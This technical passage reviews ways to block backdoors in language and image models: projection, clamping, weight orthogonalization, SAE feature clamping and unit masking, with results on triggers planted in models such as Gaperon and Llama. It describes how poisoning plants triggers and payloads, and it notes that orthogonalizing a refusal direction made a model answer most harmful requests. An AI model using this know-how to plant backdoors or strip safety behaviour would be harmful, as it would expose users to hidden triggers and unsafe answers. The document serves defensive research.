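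However, resetting to the mean did not give them perfect control. They controlled Llama 3 8B most firmly by going past each mean by half the distance between the two means, which in the worked example would put the coefficient at −0.5 instead of 2. A reset to the clean mean may therefore leave some of the behavior in place, and the overshoot from projection may help block a backdoor even while it does more damage to clean inputs.

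Kim and colleagues' corrected direction avoids the overshoot because the clean mean has no component along it, so projection is the same as clamping to the mean.

Marshall and colleagues note that when *r* is the plain difference of means, either operation removes all the information that a linear probe could use at that point in the network. Nonlinear differences can remain, and linear information may remain too if *r* was corrected with fake triggers.

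### Removing several directions

If one direction is not enough, the experimenter can remove a whole subspace. The first step is to replace the chosen directions with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and to make these the columns of a matrix *R*. Projection and clamping to the clean mean μ then become

$$h' = h - RR^\top h \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - RR^\top(h - \mu).$$

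Removing the original directions one after another does not work unless they are perpendicular. With *r*₁ = (1, 0), *r*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (2, 5), removing *r*₁ leaves (0, 5). This vector has a coefficient of 4 along *r*₂, and subtracting that component leaves (−2.4, 1.8). The component along *r*₁ is now −2.4, which is larger in magnitude than the original 2 and has the opposite sign. The two directions span the whole plane, so the correct projection leaves (0, 0).

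Removing a few directions from a residual stream with thousands of dimensions deletes only a small part of the space. The damage to the model's other behavior depends on what else it uses those directions for, and each extra direction removed adds to the risk.

### Editing the weights instead of the activations

Projecting out *r* at one layer does not stop later layers from writing along it again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies language models' tendency to derail on certain prompts, therefore removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. An experimenter can get the same result by changing the weights, instead of the activations, so that no component can write along *r*.

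To see why the two are equivalent, let $P = I - rr^\top$, the matrix that projects out *r*. The residual stream at one token position begins as an embedding *e*. Each attention block or MLP then adds a vector $W_j t_j + b_j$, where $t_j$ is the input to the component's output matrix $W_j$ and $b_j$ is a constant bias. Projecting after every addition gives

$$x_0 = Pe, \qquad x_j = P\,(x_{j-1} + W_j t_j + b_j).$$

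The vector $x_{j-1}$ already has no component along *r*, so projecting it again changes nothing, and

$$x_j = x_{j-1} + (PW_j)\,t_j + Pb_j.$$

This is the computation of an ordinary transformer with embeddings *Pe*, output matrices $PW_j$ and biases $Pb_j$. The inputs $t_j$ also agree, because each component computes its input from earlier vectors that are identical in the two versions, so the versions match from the embedding to the last layer. Arditi and colleagues, who gave this proof for refusal, call the edit weight orthogonalization.

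Editing the weights is equivalent to projection only if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream: the token embeddings, any position embeddings, the output matrices of attention blocks and MLPs, and their biases. If the experimenter misses one bias that has a coefficient of 2 along *r*, every later activation has a coefficient of 2, where projection would give 0. This leftover is the same for every input, so it cannot carry information about the trigger.

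Some architectures need additional edits. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) orthogonalized each expert's matrix separately against the same direction in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Some transformers rescale a component's output entry by entry before adding it to the residual stream. A vector that was perpendicular to *r* may not be after rescaling, so the edit has to account for it.

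Editing the weights can also reproduce a clamp to a constant. If the experimenter orthogonalizes everything and then adds *m r* to every embedding, the coefficient starts at *m* and stays there. If the clean mean differs between layers, small additions to the biases can make up the difference. Such an edit can't reproduce a clamp to a range, because that clamp's effect depends nonlinearly on the input's own coefficient.

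In practice, the choice between the two forms depends on how much control the experimenter needs. An experimenter can apply an activation edit to only some inputs, whereas a weight edit applies to every input and carries over to copies of the model.

Even removing a direction everywhere doesn't always remove the behavior. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the direction reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the test and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Arditi and colleagues' orthogonalized Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests without the model's default system prompt, but to 22.6% with it.

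### Subtraction and orthogonalization in image classifiers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* is the broadest test of these operations on backdoors. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a summary token whose final vector determines the predicted class. The researchers used publicly available backdoored 12-layer classifiers, and averaged their main results over the 33 whose backdoors worked on at least 90% of triggered images.

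One test subtracted the mean difference from the activations of triggered images at a single layer. The other orthogonalized the embedding layer and every attention and MLP output matrix. The results below are percentages of triggered images.

| Image collection | Models | Correct label after subtraction | Correct label after orthogonalization | ASR before | ASR after orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
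| CIFAR10 | 12 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 97.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR100 | 13 | 39.5 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 15.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 99.0 | 1.3 |
| All | 33 | 53.8 | 64.7 | 97.7 | 6.7 |

Subtraction restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images, while orthogonalization reduced the attack success rate to 6.7%. These figures measure different things, because an image that no longer gets the attacker's label can still get another wrong one. Both tests also measured how often images got the correct label, and orthogonalization scored 11 percentage points higher.

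That gap has several possible causes. One test subtracted a fixed amount at a single layer, using a separate vector for each token position. The other edited the weights of everything that writes to the residual stream so that the component was zero, which requires using the same direction at every position. Projection at a single layer, or subtraction at every layer, would help to separate these causes.

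The researchers also did not tune the strength of the subtraction, so a better setting might have restored more labels. Position mattered a great deal, and subtracting the vector from the summary token alone restored only 21.3% of labels. Adding the vector was more effective than subtracting it. With the vector added to all tokens, the model assigned 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class.

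#### The blended attack and the cost to the target class

Orthogonalization reduced the success rate below 5% for every attack except the blended attack on CIFAR100. The blended attack mixes a faint cartoon picture into the whole image. The table shows the CIFAR100 models trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The averages above exclude two of these models because their backdoors were too weak. The last column gives recall, the share of a class's clean images that the model labels correctly, for what appears to be the attacker's target class.

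| Attack | Trigger | ASR before and after (%) | Correct label after (%) | Target-class recall before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | small patch | 78.7 → 0.0 | 80.7 | 91 → 70 |
| Blended | picture mixed into the whole image | 99.5 → 53.9 | 22.8 | 92 → 81 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 75.8 → 0.0 | 69.8 | 75 → 14 |
| SSBA | faint pattern that varies by image | 98.0 → 0.1 | 73.6 | 89 → 74 |
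| BPP | reduced color depth | 98.2 → 0.0 | 64.0 | 73 → 38 |
| TrojanNN | patch | 99.7 → 0.0 | 55.7 | 90 → 0 |

One possible reason the blended attack resisted the edit is that its trigger looks different in each patch. The study found signs that early layers represent the parts of such a trigger with different features at different positions, so a single direction may not cover them all. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edit worked against the same kind of attack on CIFAR10.

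The recall figures show damage that is hard to see in overall accuracy. Across the 33 models, clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. But CIFAR100 has 100 equally common classes, so a model that never recognizes one of them loses only about one point. On that dataset, the edit disabled the TrojanNN model's backdoor, but the model also seems to have stopped recognizing the class that the attacker had chosen. The losses on Tiny ImageNet were milder. For the models with 10% poisoned data, recall fell from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 70% for WaNet.

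The likely cause is that the mean difference mixes the trigger with the payload. In an image classifier, the payload is a class label, so the estimated direction can include the model's ordinary evidence for that class. Clamping to the clean mean would not help, because it gives real members of the class the same coefficient as everything else. If triggered images have the same coefficients along *r* as real members, no rule based on that coefficient alone can separate them, so clamping to a range wide enough to spare the real members would also spare the triggered images.

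### Clamping individual neurons

Range clamping is older than the work on trigger directions. Earlier defenses clamped individual neurons and needed only clean data because they did not try to find the trigger's direction. *MM-BD* (2022) is based on the observation that backdoors cause unusually large activations in some neurons. It caps every neuron's activation as low as possible without much loss of accuracy on a small set of clean samples.

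Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, chose the clipping limits differently, keeping the network's outputs on 50 clean images close to the originals while limiting how confident it could become on any possible image. On CIFAR10, this reduced the average attack success rate to between 1.7% and 4.2% for five of six attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points on networks without a backdoor.

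The sixth attack adds an invisibly faint chessboard pattern to the whole image. Its success rate still averaged 26.2%, with large differences between runs, compared with 81.8% under the earlier clipping method. The chessboard raises activations only slightly above those of clean images, so an upper limit that leaves clean images unaffected can remove little of the increase.

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer. It set a lower as well as an upper limit on each neuron's activation, but only for inputs that a detector had flagged. With this defense, the attack success rate averaged 23.9% over 16 combinations of dataset and attack, while two defenses that delete suspicious words left it above 70%. Accuracy on clean inputs averaged 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for models that had never been attacked.

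The success rate varied widely by trigger, from about 10% for a rare word to about 35% for a Biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure. Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. This training weakened the defense, most of all against the sentence-structure trigger, where accuracy on triggered inputs fell from 57% to 44%.

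Limits on single neurons can fail when the trigger direction is spread over many neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation, so limiting it is range clamping with *r* along a coordinate axis. Suppose a trigger direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient along the trigger direction then also has a standard deviation of 1. A trigger that shifts this coefficient by 10 standard deviations moves each coordinate by only 10/64, or about 0.16. Clamping along the trigger direction would remove the shift, but limits on single neurons would miss it.

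### Clamping SAE features

SAE features lie between single neurons and a single trigger direction. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used them to investigate why defenses that work on one kind of poisoning often fail on another. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples already in the target class, so every label looks right.

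On Llama-3.1-8B, two existing defenses, BEEAR and CROW, reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but the rate for clean-label attacks remained around 90%. A third, RepGuard, reduced the average success rate of clean-label attacks to 30.6%, but the rate for dirty-label attacks remained at 91.7%.

#### The 2×2 comparison

Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, which gives four conditions. In each one, they measured the margin *g*, the target label's logit minus the original label's. With C for clean, P for poisoned and T for triggered, and the model's letter first, the total change in margin is

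$$g^{PT} - g^{CC} = (g^{CT} - g^{CC}) + (g^{PC} - g^{CC}) + I,$$

$$I = (g^{PT} - g^{PC}) - (g^{CT} - g^{CC}).$$

The first term is the trigger's effect on a clean model, the second is the effect of poisoned weights without the trigger, and the interaction *I* is the effect that appears only when the trigger and poisoned weights are combined. For three dirty-label attacks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the interaction made up 87% to 97% of the total, which is close to what the definition of a backdoor implies.

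The more informative step was to trace the change to individual SAE features. For each setting, the researchers took about 60 features whose contribution to the margin changed most between the clean condition and the fully backdoored one. They sorted these features into four types by average activation:

- **Interaction** features are more than twice as active in the poisoned model with the trigger as in any other condition.
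- **Suppressed** features are active in the other conditions and nearly silent in that one.
- **Weight-modified** features are more active in the poisoned model with or without the trigger.
- **Mixed** features are all the rest, and many of them are active on ordinary inputs but become more so when the backdoor is active.

The table gives one example of each type and the totals over 54 settings, which cover three models, three datasets, three kinds of trigger and both kinds of poisoning.

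| Type | Example: CC | CT | PC | PT | Dirty-label total | Clean-label total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. Zeng and colleagues conclude that dirty-label attacks create fairly separate mechanisms for the backdoor, whereas clean-label attacks build on features that the model's normal behavior also depends on.

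The contrast between the two attacks is more reliable than the exact shares. Interaction features were more common in dirty-label attacks than in clean-label ones at every threshold tested. But in the study's check on Llama, their share in dirty-label attacks was 76% at a threshold of 1.5, 49% at the main setting of 2, and 95% at 3. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of interaction features, so these figures cannot all come from applying the stated rule to the same features.

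The four types show why clamping suits features better than zeroing. Zeroing the interaction feature in the table removes almost only the backdoor's activity. Zeroing the suppressed feature has no effect because the backdoor has already silenced it, and only raising it back toward 15.6 restores its normal role. Zeroing the mixed feature would remove 27.6 units of ordinary activity along with the 25.3 that the backdoor adds.

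#### Results of clamping

To clamp, Zeng and colleagues replace the activations *z*ᵢ of a suspicious set of features *S* with reference values. If *d*ᵢ is the direction that feature *i* adds to the residual stream, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} \left(z_i^{\mathrm{ref}} - z_i\right) d_i.$$

This edit sums the one-direction clamp over several features. It changes only the chosen features and keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it avoids the disruption that Antoun and colleagues saw when they replaced whole activations with reconstructions.

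The method does not require knowing the trigger. It ranks features by how far their average activation on incoming inputs differs from their average on a small clean set, relative to their normal spread. This works best when many incoming inputs contain the trigger. If only one in ten does, the average shift is about a tenth as large as it would be if all of them did.

The reference values came either from the original base model or from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Before clamping, success rates ranged from about 61% to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest rates after clamping across the 18 settings for each dataset.

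| Dataset | ASR with base-model reference | ASR with clean fine-tuned reference |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 1.1% to 10.4% | 0.4% to 6.2% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.9% to 15.2% | 0.9% to 11.9% |
| LLM-LAT (safety-related instructions) | 0.0% to 28.2% | 0.0% to 15.4% |

Clamping was least successful on the safety data. With the base model as reference, all six attacks triggered by a writing style still succeeded 14% to 28% of the time. Clean-label attacks on Gemma also succeeded 24.0% of the time with a rare token as the trigger and 22.4% with a phrase. Those two rates fell below 2% with the clean fine-tuned model as reference, which suggests that the problem was the base model's values rather than the choice of features. Style triggers remained the hardest to block even with that reference, with success rates of up to 15.4%.

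Clean accuracy held up well. With the base-model reference, the largest drop was 3.4 points, for a clean-label attack on Llama with SST-2. With the clean fine-tuned reference, accuracy fell by at most about half a point in any setting and rose in some. Llama's accuracy under another SST-2 attack rose from 93.1% to 96.4%, presumably because the clamp transferred some of the clean model's ability. A defender who has a clean fine-tuned model could use it in place of the poisoned one, so the base-model results are more relevant to defense.

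These experiments do not directly test the four-type explanation, because the clamp selects features by a different score from the one used to define the types. Clamping only the interaction features, and then only the mixed ones, would be a better test. The success rates are also somewhat optimistic. For each setting, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest rate they reached with little loss of clean accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate to choose the best setting.

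## Choosing the layer, token position and component

An edit can use the right direction and still fail because it acts in the wrong place. The experimenter has to choose a layer, one or more token positions, and a component. The component can be the residual stream, or the output of one attention block or MLP before the model adds it to the stream.

Because the residual stream accumulates every layer's output, its coefficient along a trigger direction *r* after layer ℓ is a sum:

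$$r^\top h_\ell = r^\top h_{\mathrm{embed}} + \sum_{k \le \ell} r^\top\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right).$$

Suppose attention in layers 3 to 7 adds 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1 to this coefficient at the last position, for a total of 10, and the payload appears if later layers receive more than 5. Deleting layer 4's attention output along *r* leaves 7, so the backdoor still works. Deleting *r* from the residual stream after layer 4 removes 4, but layers 5 to 7 then add 6, which is still above 5. Deleting it after layer 7 removes all 10. Near the output, an MLP may already have converted the signal into higher scores for French words, in which case deleting *r* would no longer block the payload.

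The French trigger in Gaperon-8B roughly follows this pattern. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention assembles the trigger at the last token position in layers 3 to 7, the residual stream carries it forward, and the last MLP does most of the conversion into French.

The signal can also move between positions. In the smallest Gaperon model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger first forms at an intermediate token of the Latin phrase and reaches the phrase's final token only around layer 12 of 16. An edit to the final token at an earlier layer would miss it. During generation, each new token has its own position, and attention can carry the trigger signal there directly from the prompt. An edit at only the last prompt token may therefore change the first token of the answer but leave later ones open to the trigger's influence.

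Work on steering other behaviors shows how much the layer matters. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) added a vector for conscientiousness to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The vector did little in early layers, helped at layer 15, and at some other layers made the model worse than it was without steering. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective layers differ between concepts, so testing one fixed layer can make a workable edit look unreliable.

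### The Gaperon models and their triggers

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, including Gaperon-8B. Later papers call the smallest one Gaperon-1B. Besides the French trigger, the developers planted a second three-word Latin phrase, which switches English text to German. They added both backdoors during pretraining, when a model learns from general text.

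Each phrase appeared in 25,600 training passages that began in English and continued in the other language after the phrase. The models were trained on each passage only once, among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger was almost as reliable, at 89.6% in the smallest model, 98.3% in the 8B model and 99.0% in the largest.

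### Testing whether a feature controls the switch

Antoun and colleagues used these models to compare layers and components. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, then scored how well each feature detected a trigger using F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature).

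To find out whether a feature also controls the switch, they ablated and steered it. With *z*ᵢ for a feature's activation, *d*ᵢ for its direction and *b* for a constant, an SAE approximates an activation *h* as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Ablating a set of features *S* replaces the original activation with the same sum minus those features:

$$\hat{h}_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i.$$

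*S* contained the features with the highest F1 scores, up to ten in total. The researchers appended the trigger to 100 short English prompts and had the model generate up to 64 tokens for each, once with the full reconstruction and once with *S* removed. Language-identification software then labeled the language of each continuation.

Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation only if the model still switched languages at least 50% of the time with the full reconstruction in place, because an imperfect reconstruction can stop the switching even without an ablation.

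For steering, they added a feature's direction on prompts without a trigger:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i.$$

Here *m*ᵢ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and α ranged from 0.5 to 4. A feature counted as a causal handle if ablating it suppressed the switch or adding it induced one.

### Layer 15 of the 8B model

The clearest comparison comes from layer 15 of Gaperon-8B (the sixteenth of 32 layers, since numbering starts at zero), using SAEs trained on text with about 1% triggered examples. For each component, the table covers four SAEs that differ in size and sparsity setting.

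| Trigger | Component | Best F1 in each SAE | Switch rate with reconstruction | Switch rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 0.35 to 1.00 | 97% to 98% | 96% to 100% |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 98% to 100% | 97% to 98% |
| French | Residual stream, two valid SAEs | 1.00 | 82% and 89% | 3% and 28% |
| French | Residual stream, two invalid SAEs | 1.00 | 0% and 0% | not counted |
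| German | Attention output | 0.91 to 1.00 | 93% to 96% | 95% to 96% |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 91% to 95% | 90% to 97% |
| German | Residual stream, two valid SAEs | 1.00 | 92% and 92% | 0% and 0% |
| German | Residual stream, two invalid SAEs | 1.00 | 11% and 33% | not counted |

Ablating residual features nearly eliminated the switch to French in one SAE and eliminated the switch to German in two SAEs. No attention or MLP ablation changed the switch rate by more than 6 percentage points.

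In the best French run, 89% of the continuations after ablation were in English, so the edit mostly restored normal behavior. In the other valid French run, only 47% were in English and 28% were still in French, and the software classified the remaining quarter as neither. Ablating a single feature often produced most of the reduction. In the best runs, it lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points, compared with 79 for the whole set of features, and the German rate by 90 points, compared with 92.

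Attention may still be important to the backdoor despite these results. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP outputs only at layers 15 and 26, after the trigger signal had reached the last position. An attention feature at layer 15 can respond to the trigger while adding almost nothing to the signal already in the residual stream. Testing attention outputs in layers 3 to 7 would be fairer.

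Attention and MLP outputs also pass the 50% rule much more easily than the residual stream does. An imperfect copy of one attention output affects only one contribution among dozens, while an imperfect copy of the residual stream affects everything the model has computed up to that layer. Half of the residual-stream results failed the rule, and all of these failures came from SAEs with near-perfect detectors. Adding the reconstruction error back, as Zeng and colleagues' clamp does, would have kept those runs usable.

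### Detecting the trigger, carrying its effect and reflecting the output

Antoun and colleagues conclude that some features detect the trigger, others carry its effect forward, and others reflect an output language that is already determined. This is why a feature can be clearly linked to the payload and still be useless to ablate.

At layer 31, for example, the residual stream already includes the output of the last MLP. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It mostly raised the scores of common French words. Ablating all three candidate features did not stop the switch to French, which occurred 77% of the time, compared with 71% before. Adding any of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. The scores of French words at this layer evidently depend on much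 more than these three features.

A gradient test would also have picked these three features, which all ranked in the top 20 on most prompts. The test multiplies a feature's activation by the sensitivity of the French-minus-English logit difference to that activation, which approximates the effect of ablation with much less compute. However, a feature close to the output can score high because it helps produce the next French word, even if it doesn't control whether the model writes in French.

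Even the best detectors can fail to distinguish between the triggers. In the SAE that gave the best French result at layer 15, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers. It could score almost perfectly for each because the comparison text for one trigger didn't include the other. A feature that is active for both triggers can't determine the language just by being active, so the model needs other information to choose between French and German. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had strong detectors that responded to both triggers, compared with none of 10 in the 1B model.

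A similar division appears in models without backdoors. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled SAE features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the network mostly matched the words that activated them, and those in the last third mostly matched the words they made the model more likely to produce. Few features did both. Amplifying a feature that responds to "primary" made the model repeat "school", while amplifying a later feature for "hair" at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behavior is suboptimal.

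The French features at layer 31 promoted French words, but that doesn't make the last layers the best place to block a backdoor, because changing the language of a whole continuation takes more than making a few words more likely.

### The 1B model

The smaller model is probably an example of editing at too early a layer. With SAEs trained on the ordinary text mixture, the best German detector at layer 8 had an F1 of 0.85, but no valid ablation there reduced the switch rate by more than 4 points. At layer 12, the best F1 was only 0.25, yet ablation reduced the rate by 86 points.

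This fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that the German trigger signal reaches the final token of the phrase around layer 12. Antoun and colleagues chose features by their activity at that token, but at layer 8 the signal may not have reached it yet. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

The French results show that an ablation can also fail because of the SAE. For the same model and trigger, ablation at layer 8 reduced the switch to French by at most 5 points with SAEs trained on the ordinary mixture. When the SAEs were trained on text richer in triggers, the reduction was at least 80 points at layers 2 to 8. The SAE's design matters too. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best valid ablation with a second type of SAE, called Matryoshka BatchTopK, reduced the switch by only 6 points, compared with 79 for the main type. Such a failure rules out the selected features but not the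 layer. Projecting out a simple mean difference at the same layer would test the layer with little compute.

### Suppressing a behavior and inducing it

Ablating a signal tests whether the backdoor needs it, while adding the signal to clean prompts tests whether it is enough to produce the payload. For French, the best layer-15 SAE passed both tests, and adding one of its features switched 89% of clean prompts to French. For German, ablation could eliminate the triggered switch, but no feature in the same set of SAEs switched any clean prompts when added. Mahmoud and colleagues had found the opposite, a direction that easily produced payloads when added but did little when subtracted.

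Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was hard to induce because it makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. If so, removing a necessary feature could disrupt the language switch, but adding that feature alone would not be enough to produce a language the model is weaker in.

A German feature from their own SAEs trained without triggered text casts doubt on this explanation. It was also in the residual stream at layer 15, and it switched 93% of clean prompts to German, so a single direction can be enough. The features chosen for detecting the trigger may not be the ones that set the language. The steering formula may also contribute, because it scales each push by the feature's activity on clean prompts. A feature that is barely active without the trigger may get only a small push, even at the highest strength.

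At layer 15, these SAEs disrupted the backdoor too much for a valid ablation. At layer 26 they preserved it, and ablation reduced the switch to French from 75% to 39% and the switch to German from 92% to 39%. The best French detector at layer 26 had an F1 of only 0.17. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't reproduce this result, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose the features.

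### Selection effects and the 24B runs

Antoun and colleagues' summary tables report the best result from each group of settings, so the best F1, the best steering result and the largest valid ablation effect in one row can come from three different SAEs. They also publish the individual layer-15 runs, which avoids this problem for the central comparison.

Using the same 100 prompts to choose the best run and to report its score also inflates the result. The 79-point French reduction has a 95% interval of 70 to 87 points, so its standard error is about 4 points. If four runs were equally effective, the best would look about 4 points better than it was. This bias is too small to explain a 79-point reduction, but it could explain many of the reductions of 2 to 6 points.

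The choice of SAE can also make one layer look better than another. When the researchers trained one SAE per layer, each with 131,072 features, steering toward French peaked at 54% in layer 22. In the separate layer-15 experiment, an SAE of that size reached 4%, while one with 32,768 features reached 89%. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models recover from steering, acknowledges a related risk. Its researchers picked one of two layers in a Gemma model because it showed more of the effect they were studying.

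Antoun and colleagues also tried the 24B model, but their SAEs did not converge reliably and cost limited further attempts. Those failures provide little evidence about whether ablation would work in a larger model.

### Learning which components to remove

An optimizer can also search the whole network at once. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, attach a mask of 0 or 1 to each unit, where a unit is one output of a weight matrix in an attention block or MLP. If *G* is the backdoored model and *G*ₘ is the same model with some units switched off, training looks for a mask that minimizes

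$$\ell\big(G_m(x),\, G(x)\big) + \ell\big(G_m(\tau(x)),\, G(x)\big) + \text{a penalty for each unit removed},$$

where ℓ measures the difference between two responses. The masked model should answer both the ordinary prompt and the triggered one as the backdoored model answers the ordinary prompt. The full method also learns a second mask, for a small circuit that can produce the payload by itself. Training took 100 examples and about 30 minutes, and it requires knowing the trigger.

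Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two 8-billion-parameter models. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the kind of data used to plant the backdoor and on a different dataset.

| Model | Payload and trigger | Units removed | ASR on similar data | ASR on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | refusal, three-word phrase | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% |
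| Llama-3.1 | harmful answers, "cf" | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | wrong label, poetic style | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen-3 | refusal, three-word phrase | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen-3 | harmful answers, "cf" | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen-3 | wrong label, poetic style | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

Removing less than 0.5% of the units stopped most of the attacks, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 3.3 points. The headline result, a fall in attack success rate from 100% to 0.4%, is for the refusal backdoor in Llama. The poetic trigger was harder to block in that model and still worked on 30.1% of inputs from the new dataset.

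The choice of unit affected the results. When the mask could remove only whole attention heads, it removed 3.61% of them, and the refusal backdoor still worked 6.6% of the time on similar data and 14.4% on new data. Even 0.42% of the units in a model of this size amounts to thousands of units, scattered across its layers.

Yu and colleagues' figures for the refusal backdoor suggest that it is not confined to a compact circuit separate from the model's normal abilities, although they argue that it is. In Llama, the circuit that can produce the payload by itself contains about 1.7% of the units, and the units it shares with the cleaned model also amount to 1.7%. Nearly all of that circuit therefore remains in the cleaned model, where the backdoor no longer works. The optimizer found a set of units whose removal breaks the backdoor, which is useful for defense, but that set does not include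 every unit involved in the backdoor.

### A practical order for the sweep

For someone who knows the trigger and wants to block it with a direction, these results suggest the following order.

1. **Divide the prompts before starting.** One set is for estimating directions, another for choosing settings, and a third for the final test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 900, 300 and 300 examples for the largest behaviors in a study of steering, and 204, 68 and 68 for the smallest.

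2. **Start with the residual stream and edit every position, including generated tokens.** This gives the edit the best chance of catching the signal. Estimate a separate direction at each layer and try all the layers, since most models have only a few dozen. Raj scanned every layer at two steering strengths, then tested nine strengths in a window of nine layers around the best one. Projection has no strength to tune, so its sweep is shorter.

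3. **Use shortcuts only to save computing time.** Nguyen and colleagues rank layers without steering the model, by how widely the differences between paired activations are spread. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their top layer scored 83.4% on average across six personality traits, compared with 80.0% for a random layer and 77.6% without steering. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the choice of method made almost no difference. They did not test backdoors.

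4. **Narrow the positions at the layers that work.** Compare the last trigger token, the last prompt token and the generated tokens, separately and together. If no single layer works, try several neighboring ones. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers, while steering a range of layers lasted to the output.

5. **Test attention and MLP outputs last.** The most informative place is just before the first layer at which editing the residual stream works, because that is where the model may still be assembling the signal. If the edit uses an SAE, keep its reconstruction error in the activation and try more than one SAE before ruling out a layer.

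6. **Fix every setting, then run the final test once on the held-out prompts.** A poor result should not lead to another round of selection on the same prompts. Report the results for all layers along with the winner's.

The last step should cover side effects as well as the target behavior, because Raj found side effects harder to predict. Across four models and seven behaviors, the size of the steering effect carried over well to new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But when Raj allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point on three general tests, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on held-out data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

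## Measuring whether the backdoor is blocked

An edit fully blocks a backdoor only if the model answers a triggered prompt as it would have answered the same prompt without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often the payload appears, so it falls whenever the model produces anything else, even if that output differs from its answer to the untriggered prompt.

The model may produce a variant of the backdoored response that the counting rule doesn't match. If the rule matches only "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", it counts the backdoor as blocked when a response begins "We are sorry", even though the user still gets a refusal.

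The model may also produce nonsense. Yu and colleagues saw this while testing SafeSeek, their method for learning which units to switch off. SafeSeek normally forces every unit's mask to exactly 0 or 1 during training. A version without this step removed only 0.10% of the units and cut the ASR of Llama's refusal backdoor to 0%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 72.5% to 0%. Its score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.8% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

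Less obviously, the edit may remove an ability that the payload needs. If the model can no longer write French, its ASR would be zero even if the trigger still produced the internal state that normally causes the switch to French. Asking the edited model directly for French would expose this.

In classifiers, the trigger can keep working but push inputs toward a different wrong label. Zhao (2026) named this trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. It occurs with gradient ascent, a defense that trains the model to do badly on poisoned examples. Each training step lowers the target label's logit and raises every other label's logit in proportion to its current probability, whether or not that label is correct.

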